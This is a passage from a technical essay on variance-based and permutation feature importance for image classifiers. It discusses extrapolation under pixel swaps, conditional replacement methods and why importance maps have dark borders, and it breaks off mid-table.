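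The last column uses a formula from *Grouped variable importance with random forests and application to multiple functional data analysis* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2014), which measures a group's importance by shuffling all its features together. For nine features, the group's importance is 0.79, but the nine separate importances add up to only 0.10, which could not happen if the features were independent. If these features were a 3 by 3 patch of pixels, a map of single-pixel scores would make the patch look nearly irrelevant.

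Retraining is rarely practical for images. Computing a LOCO score for every feature of a CIFAR-10 classifier would require training 3,072 new networks, and Hahn and colleagues trained each of theirs for 120 passes through the training images. Random differences between training runs would probably also be larger than the effect of removing one pixel.

Some researchers disagree about whether LOCO and permutation importance are comparable at all. Fisher and colleagues point out that LOCO depends on two models, so it doesn't measure how much either model relies on the feature. They call it "algorithm reliance", because the two models share only the training algorithm. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that retraining makes the result depend on the training algorithm, but argue that a model is only a stand-in for the process that generated the data, and that we should first ask which property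 of that process a method estimates.

Both positions seem right for their purposes, since one concerns importance to the model and the other importance in the world. A scientist studying the data can reasonably treat one network's quirks as estimation error, but someone explaining a classifier already in use cannot, because those quirks affect its decisions.

Fisher and colleagues propose a way to study the data without depending on a single model. They calculate the highest and lowest permutation importance that a feature has in any model of a chosen type whose error is close to that of a reference model. If the highest value is low, no accurate model of that type relies on the feature, and if the lowest is high, they all do. Fisher and colleagues can compute these limits for some simpler types of model, such as linear regression, but describe the calculation for neural networks as an open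 problem.

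## Pixel combinations the classifier never saw

A swap can produce an image unlike any in the training data. Statisticians call a prediction on such an input an extrapolation, and many of them distrust importance measures that rely on it. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, make the case against permutation importance, which uses the same swap as the substitution index. A 2021 version of their paper, written with Zhou, has the blunter title *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*. The argument has four steps:

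1. In real data, features depend on each other.
2. A swap chooses the new value without regard to the other features, so it breaks this dependence.
3. Many swapped inputs therefore lie where the model had little or no training data.
4. The model's predictions there reflect how its learning method happens to fill gaps, and not a pattern it learned from the data.

If all four hold, part of the measured importance is an artefact of the gap-filling. For example, if a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy values tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) gives the further examples of patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure and people who finished high school before they were born.

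The first two steps are hard to dispute for photographs. The other two depend on the size of the swap and on the model.

### Two correlated features among ten

Hooker and Mentch tested the argument on data where they knew the right answer. Their target is a weighted sum of ten features, which Borgonovo and colleagues later reused. The first two features have a correlation of 0 or 0.9, and the other eight are independent. Hooker and Mentch generated the first two with a Gaussian copula, which draws two correlated normal variables and converts each to the desired marginal distribution.

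They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 examples and ranked the features by permutation importance. The text gives 50 repetitions, but the caption of the main figure mentions 10 models. With no correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked x_1 and x_2 above x_3, x_4 and x_5, which have the same weight, and often above x_9, which has a larger weight. The linear regressions still ranked the features correctly.

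A simpler experiment shows why. The target is now x_1 plus noise, and x_2 has no effect on it but has a correlation of 0.9 with x_1. The training examples lie along the diagonal of a square, while the swapped examples fill the whole square. Each tree in a forest divides the square into boxes and predicts the average target of the training examples in each box. Suppose we change x_2 from 0.1 to 0.9 in an example at (0.1, 0.1). The correct prediction is still about 0.1, but there are no training examples near the new point, so its box must include examples from farther away. In some trees these are near (0.1, 0.1) and the prediction is about 0.1, while in others they are near (0.9, 0.9) and the prediction is about 0.9. The forest averages the trees' predictions, so its prediction rises when x_2 does.

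Neural networks failed differently. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on the same problem, the networks disagreed much more in the empty corners than along the diagonal. Random errors like these do not cancel in a measure that squares the changes. For example, adding an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each finite change raises the average squared change by 0.09.

More training data reduces the bias but doesn't always remove it. In another version, Hooker and Mentch gave x_1 and x_2 a weight of 0.8, so their correct average rank was 4, counting from the least important feature. A larger training set removed the bias when the correlation was small, but when it was large, the average rank fell as the training set grew to 5,000 examples and never went below 5.

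### A repeat of the test, and house prices in Boston

When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test with 2,000 examples and 50 repetitions, the correlation raised the importance of x_1 and x_2 only in the random forest, not in the neural network. Extrapolation error is therefore not inevitable for a neural network, even at a correlation of 0.9. The two teams used different software to train their networks.

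Borgonovo and colleagues' table of correct values contains an oddity. It lists twice the total index, τ_j, which we can also work out exactly:

| Features | Weight | Exact value, no correlation | Exact value, correlation 0.9 | Published value, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1, x_2 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| x_3, x_4, x_5 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| x_6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x_7 | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
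| x_8 | 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.112 |
| x_9 | 1.2 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.253 |
| x_10 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.395 |

The features from x_3 onwards are independent of x_1 and x_2, and the target is a sum, so a correlation between x_1 and x_2 cannot change their indices. But in the published table, all their nonzero indices rise by about 5%. Sampling noise would have moved them by different amounts, so the cause is probably a scaling error in the calculation. The rise doesn't affect the ranking, and it is small compared with the fall in the indices of x_1 and x_2.

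Borgonovo and colleagues also studied the Boston house price dataset, which has 13 features and 506 entries. Their most accurate model was a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. Under ordinary shuffling, its most important feature was ZN, the proportion of land with large lots, which scored about 220, while the crime rate scored about 95. When the replacement values were consistent with the other features, these scores fell to 0.72 and 0.65.

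A value of 220 is suspicious even without the comparison. Always predicting the average house price would give a mean squared error of about 84, the variance of the prices, and the regression's error after the shuffle is more than twice that. The same regression predicts a price of −1,000 for one of the artificial houses used by SHAP, a popular Shapley-value method, although the average price is 22.5 on the same scale.

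Part of the fall to 0.72 comes from the change of definition, because conditional replacement changes a feature less than marginal replacement does. But this is unlikely to explain the whole fall, since in a model without interactions, a 300-fold fall would require the other features to explain 99.7% of the variance of ZN. The product terms in the regression are a more likely cause. The regression fits the data well where large lots go with low crime, but its product terms can take extreme values when a swap combines large lots with high crime.

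The random forest was the least affected of the three Boston models, although it was the most affected in the ten-feature test. A forest averages prices from its training data, so it can never predict −1,000. A plain linear regression is also safe, because its slope is the same everywhere, but adding products of features removes that protection. The neural network fell between the other two models. Its two leading features, highway access and tax, had several times higher importance under ordinary shuffling than under restricted shuffling.

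These results suggest comparing the distribution of a model's predictions before and after the swaps, as Borgonovo and colleagues do. For the Boston regression, their plot of predictions after the swaps has a long tail of absurd prices. The comparison needs no extra model runs, because pixel swapping already computes both sets of outputs. If the logits on swapped images go far beyond their range on real images, extrapolation is distorting the index. If they don't, the index may still be distorted, but not by extreme outputs like those in the Boston regression.

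### One pixel, a patch, a whole image

Measured by Euclidean distance, an image with one feature swapped is very close to a real one. Suppose for simplicity that all the features have the same variance. The expected squared distance between two random images is then a sum of equal terms, one per feature, and swapping one feature contributes only one of those terms. The typical distance moved is therefore 1/√784, or 1/28, of the distance between two digit images, and 1/55 of the distance between two CIFAR-10 images.

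But the swap may move the image in a direction in which real images hardly vary. Suppose the pixels around a spot of clear sky predict its brightness to within 0.03 (one standard deviation), and a typical swap changes it by 0.35. The new value is then about 12 standard deviations from the predicted one. On a textured surface or at the edge of an object, the neighbours predict the pixel less well, so the same swap may give an ordinary value. The third step of the argument is therefore stronger for some parts of an image than for others.

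The fourth step is the weakest when only one pixel is swapped, because we still know the correct label. A photograph of a cat with one odd pixel is still a photograph of a cat, whereas nobody can say what a house should cost in a neighbourhood that could not exist. We can therefore compare the network's loss on the swapped images with its loss on the originals. If the average loss hardly rises, the network classifies the swapped images about as well as real ones.

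The index can still be positive in that case, and its pattern may be peculiar to one network. Hooker and Mentch's comparison of 100 networks suggests a test. We train a few networks that differ only in their random starting values, and compute the index for each with the same originals and donors. Pixels that score highly in every network probably reflect something in the training data. If the ranking changes from network to network, it mostly reflects how each network happens to respond to pixel combinations it never saw in training.

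Swapping a patch breaks fewer pairs of neighboring pixels if all the new pixels come from the same donor. An 8 by 8 patch contains 112 pairs of pixels that are side by side or one above the other, and another 32 pairs cross its border. A patch from a single donor keeps the 112 inner pairs as they were in a real photograph and breaks only the 32 at the border. If each pixel came from a different donor, all 144 would break. A single-donor patch therefore breaks half a pair per pixel, compared with four for a pixel swapped on its own.

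Swapping in a patch may leave a visible square seam, which few training photographs contain, and the network may respond to the seam instead of the missing content. The patch can also bring in part of another object, such as a cat's ear beside a ship, and if it is large enough, the original label may no longer be right. A patch that covers the whole image creates no unfamiliar combinations of pixels, because the result is the donor photograph. The risk of extrapolation is therefore greatest somewhere between one pixel and the full image.

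Every step of the argument applies to an image of independently drawn pixels, as in the experiments of Hoyt and Owen. Drawing the pixels independently removes the dependence between all 1,512 neighbouring pairs in a 28 by 28 grid, and the resulting image has no correct label. If the pixels keep their marginal distributions, the average squared distance from this speckled image to a random training image is exactly the same as for a new real digit, so average distance does not reveal the problem. However, the real digit probably has a few close matches in the training set, while the speckled image has none. Indices computed on such images validly describe the function, but we have little reason to expect them to describe how the network recognises digits.

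### Drawing replacements that fit the other pixels

The most direct remedy is to draw the new value from the feature's conditional distribution, which gives the total index τ_j instead of the substitution index. With enough data, we could use only donors that resemble the original. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* describes a version for random forests by Strobl and colleagues (2008), which bins the examples by the values of the correlated features and shuffles the feature only within each bin.

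We might sort images by whether each of a pixel's four adjacent pixels is dark, medium or bright. This gives 81 bins, with an average of about 120 images per bin in a collection of 10,000, although some bins would be nearly empty. Matching on 20 pixels would give about 3.5 billion bins. We therefore have to choose between a rough match on a few neighbours and a model of how the pixels depend on each other.

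Borgonovo and colleagues build such a model from residuals, following an idea of Fisher and colleagues. In its simple form, we predict the feature from all the others, and the residual is the actual value minus the prediction. We then shuffle the residuals among the examples and add each one to the prediction for its new example. The result can be out of range. For example, if the predicted brightness is 0.95 and the new residual is 0.2, the new value is 1.15, which is above the maximum of 1 for white.

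Their solution is to transform the features first:

1. Replace each value by its rank among all the values of that feature, expressed as a percentile.
2. Convert the percentile to the matching value, or score, of a standard normal distribution. The 90th percentile becomes 1.28.
3. Predict the feature's normal score from the scores of the other features, and take the residual. If the prediction is 1.0, the residual is 0.28.
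4. Shuffle the residuals among the examples and add them back. A borrowed residual of −0.5 gives a new score of 0.5.
5. Convert the new score to a percentile, here the 69th, and use the value at that percentile as the replacement.

The replacement value is always within the range of real values. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new examples follow the same distribution as the originals if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the features. In the ten-feature test, which was built with a Gaussian copula, the method's estimates were close to the correct values of 2τ_j for the linear model and the neural network, but varied more for the forest.

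The method is harder to apply to images. It needs a separate prediction model for every feature, which means 3,072 models for CIFAR-10. Many pixels are black in most of the digit images, and it's unclear which percentile a black pixel should have if 80% of the images share its value. A Gaussian copula also cannot describe strokes and edges well, because it reduces all dependence to correlations between pairs of pixels.

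A second way to generate replacements is to use knockoffs, which statisticians developed to select relevant features while limiting the share of false discoveries. A knockoff generator gives every example an artificial copy of each feature, such that swapping any features with their copies leaves the joint distribution unchanged. To measure the importance of x_j, we replace it with its copy. The same generator works for every feature, which is convenient when there are thousands. Borgonovo and colleagues again apply the Gaussian transformation first, then convert the copies back.

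They state that, for a perfect predictor under a Gaussian copula, both methods give twice the total index. This does not follow for knockoffs. Jansen's identity holds only if the replacement is independent of the original value given the other features, and the definition of a knockoff does not require this. An exact duplicate of the original data satisfies the definition, but replacing a feature with its duplicate changes nothing, so its importance would be zero. Practical generators try to make the copies differ from the originals, and the estimated importance depends on how far they succeed.

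On the Boston data, the knockoff method gives ZN an importance of 54, which is 75 times the 0.72 from the residual method. Both methods are meant to preserve the dependence between features, so at least one of them fails to do so here. Both results are far below the 220 from ordinary shuffling, which is evidence that shuffling exaggerates the importance of ZN, but 0.72 is not a reliable estimate of the true figure.

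### Small steps within the data

Apley and Zhu introduced accumulated local effects (ALE) in 2020 as a way to plot how a model's output depends on one feature. ALE avoids large changes to the feature by making small ones and adding up their effects on the output.

Borgonovo and colleagues derive two importance measures from ALE. The first divides the feature's range into K intervals, moves each example's value from one end of its interval to the other, and takes half the average squared change in the model's output. The result depends heavily on K. For a feature with a weight of 1 and a range from 0 to 1, each change is 1/K, so ten intervals give an index of 0.005, while an ordinary swap would give 0.083. In the ten-feature test, both the values and the ranking were far from correct. The second measure divides each change by the width of the interval, which makes it an average squared slope.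 At a correlation of 0.9, it gave equal scores to all five features with a weight of 1.

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, from December 2025, has a more elaborate version that reconstructs the effect of large changes from small ones:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain equal numbers of examples.
2. For each example, set the feature to the lower and then the upper end of its interval, and record the difference in the output. This is the local effect.
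3. Choose one local effect from each interval and add them up from left to right. The running total is a curve that covers the feature's whole range.
4. Repeat until every local effect belongs to a curve.
5. Take the variance of the curves' heights, over all the curves and all the feature's values in the data.

If the feature has no interactions, all the curves have the same shape and the result is the variance of the feature's own contribution, whatever its correlations. This is also what the substitution index measures in that case. If there are interactions, the result depends on which local effects we join. The paper's preferred version joins examples whose other features are similar. Joining the smallest effects with the smallest and the largest with the largest is simpler, but random noise in the model then inflates the result. In one random forest, the simple version gave an irrelevant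 feature an importance of 0.213, compared with 0.041 for the preferred version. (These and the following figures are square roots.)

The paper tests the method on two features that lie close to a diagonal line and should have nearly equal importance. It trains 100 neural networks, each on a fresh sample of 200 examples:

| Measure | Mean for x_1 | Standard deviation | Mean for x_2 | Standard deviation |
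|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.474 | 0.130 | 0.513 | 0.187 |
| ALE, preferred version | 0.289 | 0.034 | 0.308 | 0.031 |

The two measures are on different scales, but both are correct on average. Permutation importance varied far more from network to network, and in the worst case it was 0.201 for one feature and 0.930 for the other. This matches the disagreement that Hooker and Mentch found in the empty corners. In a second test, with four features and 10,000 examples, permutation importance ranked the features correctly for a neural network and a boosted tree model but not for a random forest, although all three models predicted equally well on real data. ALE ranked the features correctly for all three.

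This is mildly encouraging for neural networks trained on large datasets, though it involves only four features, far fewer than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. The amount of computation ALE needs would be manageable. It runs the model twice per example and feature, so 10,000 CIFAR-10 images would take about 61 million runs, as many as pixel swapping needs for 20,000 pairs of images.

ALE, however, needs features that vary gradually. If a pixel is always either black or white, the only possible step is from one to the other, which is as large a change as a swap would make. Most pixels in the digit images are close to this. Even for a grey pixel, the preferred version of ALE has to identify which of thousands of other pixels interact with it to join the right local effects.

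### Filling in with a generative model

For images, a more natural source of conditional replacements is a generative model, which can fill in a hidden pixel or region to fit the rest of the image. Mase and colleagues describe an early version by Frye and colleagues, who used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each example into a few numbers and can generate new examples from such numbers. Mase and colleagues object that the filled-in examples are still artificial, so the explanation of the classifier now depends on the quality of a second black box.

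This objection weakens as generators improve, but even a perfect generator would have a different problem with single pixels. It would nearly always fill in a value close to the original, so the measured importance would be tiny. Generators are more useful for changing things people can name.

Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024), in *DEPICT*, do this with a diffusion model, which generates an image from a caption by gradually removing noise. They argue that shuffling a chair's pixels among photographs makes little sense, but that the word "chair" is easy to shuffle among captions. They generate one set of images from the original captions and another from captions with one concept shuffled. The concept's importance is the drop in the classifier's performance from the first set to the second. Comparing generated images with each other, instead of with real photographs, prevents the generator's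 general flaws from counting as importance.

The method relies on three assumptions, which Jabbour and colleagues check. The captions must cover the relevant concepts, the classifier must work about as well on generated images as on real ones, and changing one concept must not change the others. They test the last assumption with a separate classifier that detects each concept.

In Jabbour and colleagues' first experiment, images contained any combination of six coloured shapes, and 100 classifiers gave each shape a known weight. The correlation between measured importance and the true weights was 0.92 for DEPICT, 0.73 for LIME, which explains single predictions with a simple local model, and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. The comparison somewhat favours DEPICT because LIME and Grad-CAM produce maps for single images, which the researchers had to convert into rankings by measuring how much each map overlapped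 with each shape. The second experiment used photographs and 15 classifiers that each relied mainly on one concept, such as a person or a television. DEPICT identified the main concept for all 15.

DEPICT moves the extrapolation problem from pixels to concepts. Shuffling the captions can still combine concepts that rarely occur together, so a generator might have to draw a sofa in the sea. The image may look realistic in every detail and still be unlike anything the classifier saw in training. The six-shape experiment could not reveal this problem because each shape appeared independently of the others.

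### Using only real examples

Mase and colleagues rule out artificial inputs altogether. Their method, cohort Shapley, explains the prediction for a target example by comparing it with groups of real examples. It starts with the average prediction over the whole dataset, then keeps only the examples that are similar to the target in one feature and records how the average changes. It repeats this with a second feature, and so on, until the remaining examples are similar to the target in every feature. A feature's importance is the change in the average prediction when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of the features.

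Cohort Shapley needs only a model's predictions, not access to the model itself. Mase and colleagues apply it to COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The program did not use race as an input, but cohort Shapley can still give race some importance because race is associated with inputs the program did use. In their small worked example, the output depends on only two of three features. The third gets an importance of zero when the features are independent, but 0.03 when one combination of values never occurs. They consider it an advantage in questions of fairness that an unused feature can get some importance, but acknowledge that telling a loan applicant to change a feature the model ignores would be bad advice.

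With thousands of pixels, the groups run out of examples. If each condition removed half of the remaining images, a collection of 10,000 would be down to the target alone after about 14 pixels. Correlated pixels would slow this down, but in nearly every order most pixels would still be added after only the target was left, and would get no credit. The result would mostly reflect how small sets of pixels are associated with the output rather than how the classifier uses each pixel.

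### Faithful to the model or to the data?

Someone who wants to know how a trained function responds to its inputs can answer the objection by pointing out that the output on a swapped image is exactly what the network returns for that image, so it contains no error. The random forest in Hooker and Mentch's second experiment does respond to x_2 in the empty corners, and an importance of zero would misdescribe it. Jabbour and colleagues similarly defend permutation importance on the grounds that when two features are highly correlated and the model relies on only one of them, shuffling identifies which one.

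Mase and colleagues partly accept this reply, noting that studying a model is easier than studying the world because we can run a model on any input. But they want to explain real decisions, and they do not think people should trust an explanation that depends on inputs that could never occur. They cite an attack by Slack and colleagues, in which an algorithm makes unfair predictions about real people but passes as fair because of its predictions on artificial data. The same attack could work against pixel swapping if a network learned to detect isolated odd pixels.

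Verdinelli and Wasserman want to learn about the world rather than a model, so their decorrelated index requires the true relationship between features and target, even at combinations that hardly ever occur. They found that flexible estimates behave poorly when features are highly correlated. They compare this to linear regression, where the correlation between features affects a coefficient's confidence interval but not its value. They therefore assume a simpler form for the relationship, which lets them use data from more common combinations to estimate it at the rare ones. We can run a network on any image, so we face this difficulty only if we treat the network's response as evidence about photographs.

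Conditional replacement avoids the gaps but measures something different. Hooker and Mentch judge ordinary shuffling by whether it ranks features by their weights, but the alternatives they recommend don't do so either. These include conditional replacement, LOCO and a variant that shuffles the feature in the training data before retraining. At a correlation of 0.9, they all reduce the importance of x_1 and x_2. The exact values in the table above place both features below x_7, which has only half their weight. Their average rank is 2.5 instead of the correct 6, a larger error than if shuffling had placed both just above x_9. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* treats this underestimation as just as serious as extrapolation.

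This drawback would be severe for pixels. If the output is a weighted sum of pixels with equal variances, each pixel's total index is proportional to its squared weight times the share of its variance that the other pixels do not explain. A pixel whose neighbours explain 99% of its variance needs ten times the weight of an independent pixel to get the same score.

Hooker and Mentch suggest removing or shuffling correlated features together. For images, we can do this by swapping in a whole patch from a single donor image. Most neighbouring pixels then still come from the same image, and the swap also replaces the neighbours that would otherwise make each pixel look redundant. However, the resulting importance map is coarser, and the patch leaves a seam whose effect we have to check.

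## Maps of importance over the image

We draw each pixel's index at the pixel's position, with brighter points for larger values. The resulting heat map has the same grid as the images, but each value is an average over the whole collection, so the map doesn't depict any single image.

A colour image has three indices per pixel. We can draw separate maps for red, green and blue, or average the three indices into a single map. Hahn and colleagues do both. The averaged map can differ from a map made by swapping a pixel's three values together. Suppose that every photograph in a collection is grey, so the three values at each pixel are equal, and let v be their variance:

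| Output | Average of the three indices | Index when all three values are swapped together |
|---|---|---|
| Red + green + blue | v | 9v |
| Red − green | 2v/3 | 0 |

The second output responds only to a difference between red and green, which no photograph in this collection contains. The averaged map would still show the pixel as important, because swapping one colour at a time creates that difference.

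Hoyt and Owen show ten maps at a time, one per digit, on a shared brightness scale from black for zero to white for the largest value in any of the ten. This lets readers compare the digits, but some of the maps are almost entirely black, which hides any pattern within them.

### Handwritten digits

Hoyt and Owen mapped first-order and total indices for all ten probabilities and all ten logits. They sampled each pixel independently from the values it takes in images of the digit 0, so the network's inputs were speckled images with ink roughly where a 0 has it.

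For the probability of a zero, the map of total indices has a bright spot just left of the centre that is missing from the first-order map. The pixels there take part in the most interactions. The same region is bright in the maps for 2 and 8, so Hoyt and Owen suggest that it helps the network distinguish zeros from twos and eights. The ten probabilities add up to 1, so a swap that lowers the probability of a zero must raise others, and judging by the maps, these are often 2 and 8. The inputs were speckled images, so this may not hold for real zeros.

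The spot is fainter in the maps for the logits. Hoyt and Owen conclude that softmax introduced much but not all of this region's interaction. For example, suppose there are only two classes and a swap always lowers the logit of "zero" by 4 relative to the other class's logit. If the logit of "zero" was 8 higher before the swap, its probability falls from 0.9997 to 0.98. If it was 4 higher, the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.5. The pixel's effect on the probability therefore depends on the other pixels, even though its effect on the logit does not.

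Sampling from zeros also limits what the maps can show. Most zeros have a dark hole in the middle, so a swap rarely puts ink there. A pixel in the hole will therefore get a low index, even if ink there would be strong evidence against a zero. Hoyt and Owen include no maps for the other 12 pixel distributions they tried.

They add that such maps are informative when the images are aligned, so that a given pixel means much the same thing in each one. The creators of MNIST scaled the digits to a standard size and centred them. Many other image collections are less carefully aligned.

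### Small colour photographs

In CIFAR-10, the same pixel may fall on a ship's hull in one photograph and on open sky in another, so a heat map can show which positions matter but not which parts of an object.

Hahn and colleagues made maps for LeNet-5, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101, using 20,000 finite changes per feature and the loss on the true class as the output. All three maps have high values in the centre and low values near the border, as do the separate maps for red, green and blue. The main difference is that LeNet-5's map has a considerably wider border of near-zero values.

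Hahn and colleagues attribute the dark borders to the objects usually being in the centre of the photograph. They suggest that LeNet's border may be wider because the larger networks have a more complex decision process that uses more of the image. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper doesn't test either.

Objects are more central in some standard photograph collections than in others. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) reports that a point at the centre of the photograph falls inside the box around the target object 69.6% of the time in VOC07, but only 27.8% of the time in COCO. Objects in CIFAR-10 are probably at least as central as those in VOC07, since each photograph is tiny and has a single label. A map that was always brightest in the centre would therefore look convincing on such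 photographs, whatever the network did.

### Other reasons for a dark border

A pixel that hardly varies across images gets a low index even if changing it would strongly affect the network's output. If the output is a weighted sum of pixels, each index is the squared weight times the pixel's variance. With equal weights, a pixel with a standard deviation of 0.3 scores 36 times as high as one with a standard deviation of 0.05.

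Low variance must darken the borders of the digit maps, because the outermost pixels are nearly always black. It is less likely to explain dark borders in the maps for photographs, where the edge may show sky, grass or a white wall. We can check by computing the variance at each position, which doesn't require the network. Dividing each index by the pixel's variance would correct for differences in variance if the model were a weighted sum of the pixels, but the ratio is unreliable for pixels that are almost constant, because their index and variance depend on a handful of images.

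The design of the network could also darken the border. All three of Hahn and colleagues' networks are convolutional, which means they slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image and compute one value for each window of pixels they cover. Pixels near the edge fall in fewer windows. Many networks partly compensate by zero padding, which surrounds the image with zeros. With a 3 by 3 kernel, an interior pixel is in nine windows, while a corner pixel is in one without padding, four with one pixel of padding and nine with two (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020, *Mind the Pad*).

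These differences compound from layer to layer. Alsallakh and colleagues measure the overall effect by counting the paths through which each pixel can influence the final convolutional layer. We can do the same for the classic LeNet-5 design, which has two convolutional layers with 5 by 5 kernels and no padding, each followed by a step that merges blocks of 2 by 2 values. The table gives the number of paths for pixels on a line from the middle of one side to the centre of a 32 by 32 image, as a share of the number at the centre:

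| Distance from the edge | No padding | Two pixels of zero padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 4% | 40% |
| 4 pixels | 36% | 92% |
| 8 pixels | 76% | 100% |
| 12 pixels | 100% | 100% |

Without padding, a corner pixel has one path through the network for every 625 that a central pixel has. If the weights are random, a pixel's average squared effect is roughly proportional to its number of paths, so the importance map of an unpadded LeNet would have a dark border even before training. Computing the map for an untrained network would therefore be a useful control.

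Hahn and colleagues describe their LeNet as two convolutional layers with max-pooling followed by two linear layers, and don't mention padding. PyTorch, the software they used, adds none by default, whereas standard ResNets and DenseNets use padding. The wide border in the LeNet map may therefore be due to missing padding and unrelated to the complexity of the network's decisions.

Path counts cannot fully explain the dim border, so the trained weights must matter as well. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the band with fewer paths is twice as wide in ResNet-101 as in ResNet-50, and that it covers a larger share of smaller images. From path counts alone, ResNet-101 should have a wide dim border on 32-pixel photographs, yet its near-zero border was narrower than LeNet's.

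Alsallakh and colleagues found direct evidence that padding can suppress a network's response at certain positions. Their traffic light detector gave a clearly visible light a score of only 7% when the light fell within a particular band of the image. Shifting the image up or down made the light detectable again. When they replaced the zeros in the padding with mirrored values and retrained the detector, its average precision rose from 49.6% to 57.0% at a common threshold.

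Padding also gives the network information about position. A kernel does the same calculation everywhere, so a network can learn to ignore the border only if it has information about where the border is. LeNet's linear layers have separate weights for each position. ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 average over all positions before the final layer, so they need another source of this information. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, trained a small module to recover horizontal position from the internal values of VGG-16, another convolutional network. The rank correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.74 with zero padding and 0.38 without it.

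### Separating the explanations

Islam and colleagues also ran an experiment that we could adapt to heat maps. They pasted CIFAR-10 photographs at random grid positions on a larger blank canvas and trained ResNet-18 networks to classify them. On a white canvas with room for 3 by 3 photographs, accuracy was about 82% with or without zero padding. On a 13 by 13 canvas, accuracy was 79.7% with padding and 24.9% without. A black canvas mostly prevented this drop, because black surroundings act like zero padding.

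They measured accuracy, not the importance of pixels. To measure importance, we would swap pixels between photographs on the canvas, taking each replacement value from the same place in the donor photograph. A pixel of the photograph would then vary equally, and show the same kind of content, wherever we pasted the photograph. When the photograph is in a corner of the canvas, two of its sides lie on the canvas border and the other two face the interior. The explanations predict different maps:

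| Explanation | Sides on the canvas border | Sides facing the interior |
|---|---|---|
| Objects are in the centre of the photograph | Dark | Dark |
| Pixels at the edge of the photograph vary little | Dark | Dark |
| The network treats its own border differently | Dark | Brighter |

We could distinguish between the first two explanations using the pixel variances. We would have to repeat the test with several canvas colours, because the edge of the pasted photograph may itself affect the network.

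If the map is dim at its border because of how the network treats the image's edge, comparing kinds of padding could show why. Circular padding, which continues the image from the opposite edge, puts every pixel in the same number of windows and gives the network less information about position than ordinary zero padding does. Two pixels of zero padding with a 3 by 3 kernel also put every pixel in the same number of windows, but give the network more information about position. If the border of the map brightened with both, the number of windows would be the likely cause. If it brightened only with circular padding, the network had probably learned to give the border less weight. Two-pixel padding enlarges the output of every layer, so this comparison would suit a shallow network best.

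Asymmetry in the existing ResNet map would be an easier clue to check. With 32 by 32 images, the layers that reduce the resolution use the padding only at the top and left, so pixels at the bottom and right have fewer paths through the network. The position of the objects gives no reason to expect this pattern. Retraining on 33 by 33 images should remove the asymmetry, since Alsallakh and colleagues show that padding is even when an image's sides are one pixel longer than a multiple of 32.

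### Checking a map against a known answer

There was no known answer against which to check the digit maps or the photograph maps, but Hahn and colleagues also tested their indices on a network trained to imitate a simulator of nuclear waste disposal, which has 12 independent inputs. The largest normalised indices were 0.66 for the flow rate of a stream and 0.63 for the speed of water through the first layer of rock, and the estimates agreed with published results. This supports the estimation procedure but provides little evidence about correlated pixels in a convolutional network.

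To check whether the maps understate importance near the edges, we could add a small grey square to every training photograph and make its brightness depend partly on the class. One network would learn from photographs with the square at the edge, and another from photographs with the square in the centre. The squares would vary equally and carry the same information. If shuffling the squares among the photographs lowered both networks' accuracy by the same amount, both maps should highlight the square about equally. If the square were much dimmer in the map for the edge network, dark borders in other maps might not mean that the border pixels are unimportant.

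### Masks over the regions of one image

Fel and colleagues avoid correlated features by changing what counts as a feature. They explain the classifier's output for one image at a time, and their features are random numbers that control how visible each region of the image is:

1. Divide the image into a grid of 11 by 11 regions.
2. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1 for each region, independently of the others.
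3. Blend each pixel with a fixed baseline, such as black. The new value is m times the original plus (1 − m) times the baseline.
4. Record the classifier's score for the class of interest.
5. Redraw the number for one region, keep the others, and record the score again.
6. Estimate the region's total index with Jansen's formula, and draw the 121 indices as a smoothed map over the image.

With black as the baseline, a mask value of m = 0.25 changes a pixel's brightness from 0.8 to 0.2. The researchers draw the mask values independently, even when the pixels are correlated. The total index is therefore a sum of variance components again, and its difference from the first-order index measures interactions. In one example, the tips of a lynx's ears affect the classifier's output mainly in combination with an eye.

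With N pairs of masks and d regions, the method takes N(d + 2) runs, with N for each of the two sets of masks and N for each region. Fel and colleagues used N = 32 and 121 regions, so each image took 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs. Only the first-order indices require runs on the second set of masks, so computing the total indices alone would take 3,904. They used quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the masks more evenly than independent random draws.

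In 2021, the results compared well with those of RISE, then a leading method that also hides random parts of an image and needs only the classifier's outputs. Here are the scores for two versions of the ResNet-50 network:

| Method | Brightest point falls on the object, VOC07 | Same test, COCO | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6% | 27.8% | – |
| RISE | 86.4% | 54.7% | 0.127 |
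| Masks with total indices | 89.6% | 57.3% | 0.121 |

The deletion score measures how quickly the classifier's output falls as we grey out the pixels that a map ranks highest. Greying out pixels in random order gave a score of 0.235. The new method took 6.4 seconds per image, compared with 13.2 for RISE.

Neither test compares a map with a known correct answer. The first gives a high score to a map that highlights the object even if the classifier relies on the background, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. The deletion test does depend on the classifier's behaviour, but it hides pixels in much the same way as the masks do, so it may favour methods based on masking.

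Masks change the question as well as the features:

| | Pixel swaps | Masks |
|---|---|---|
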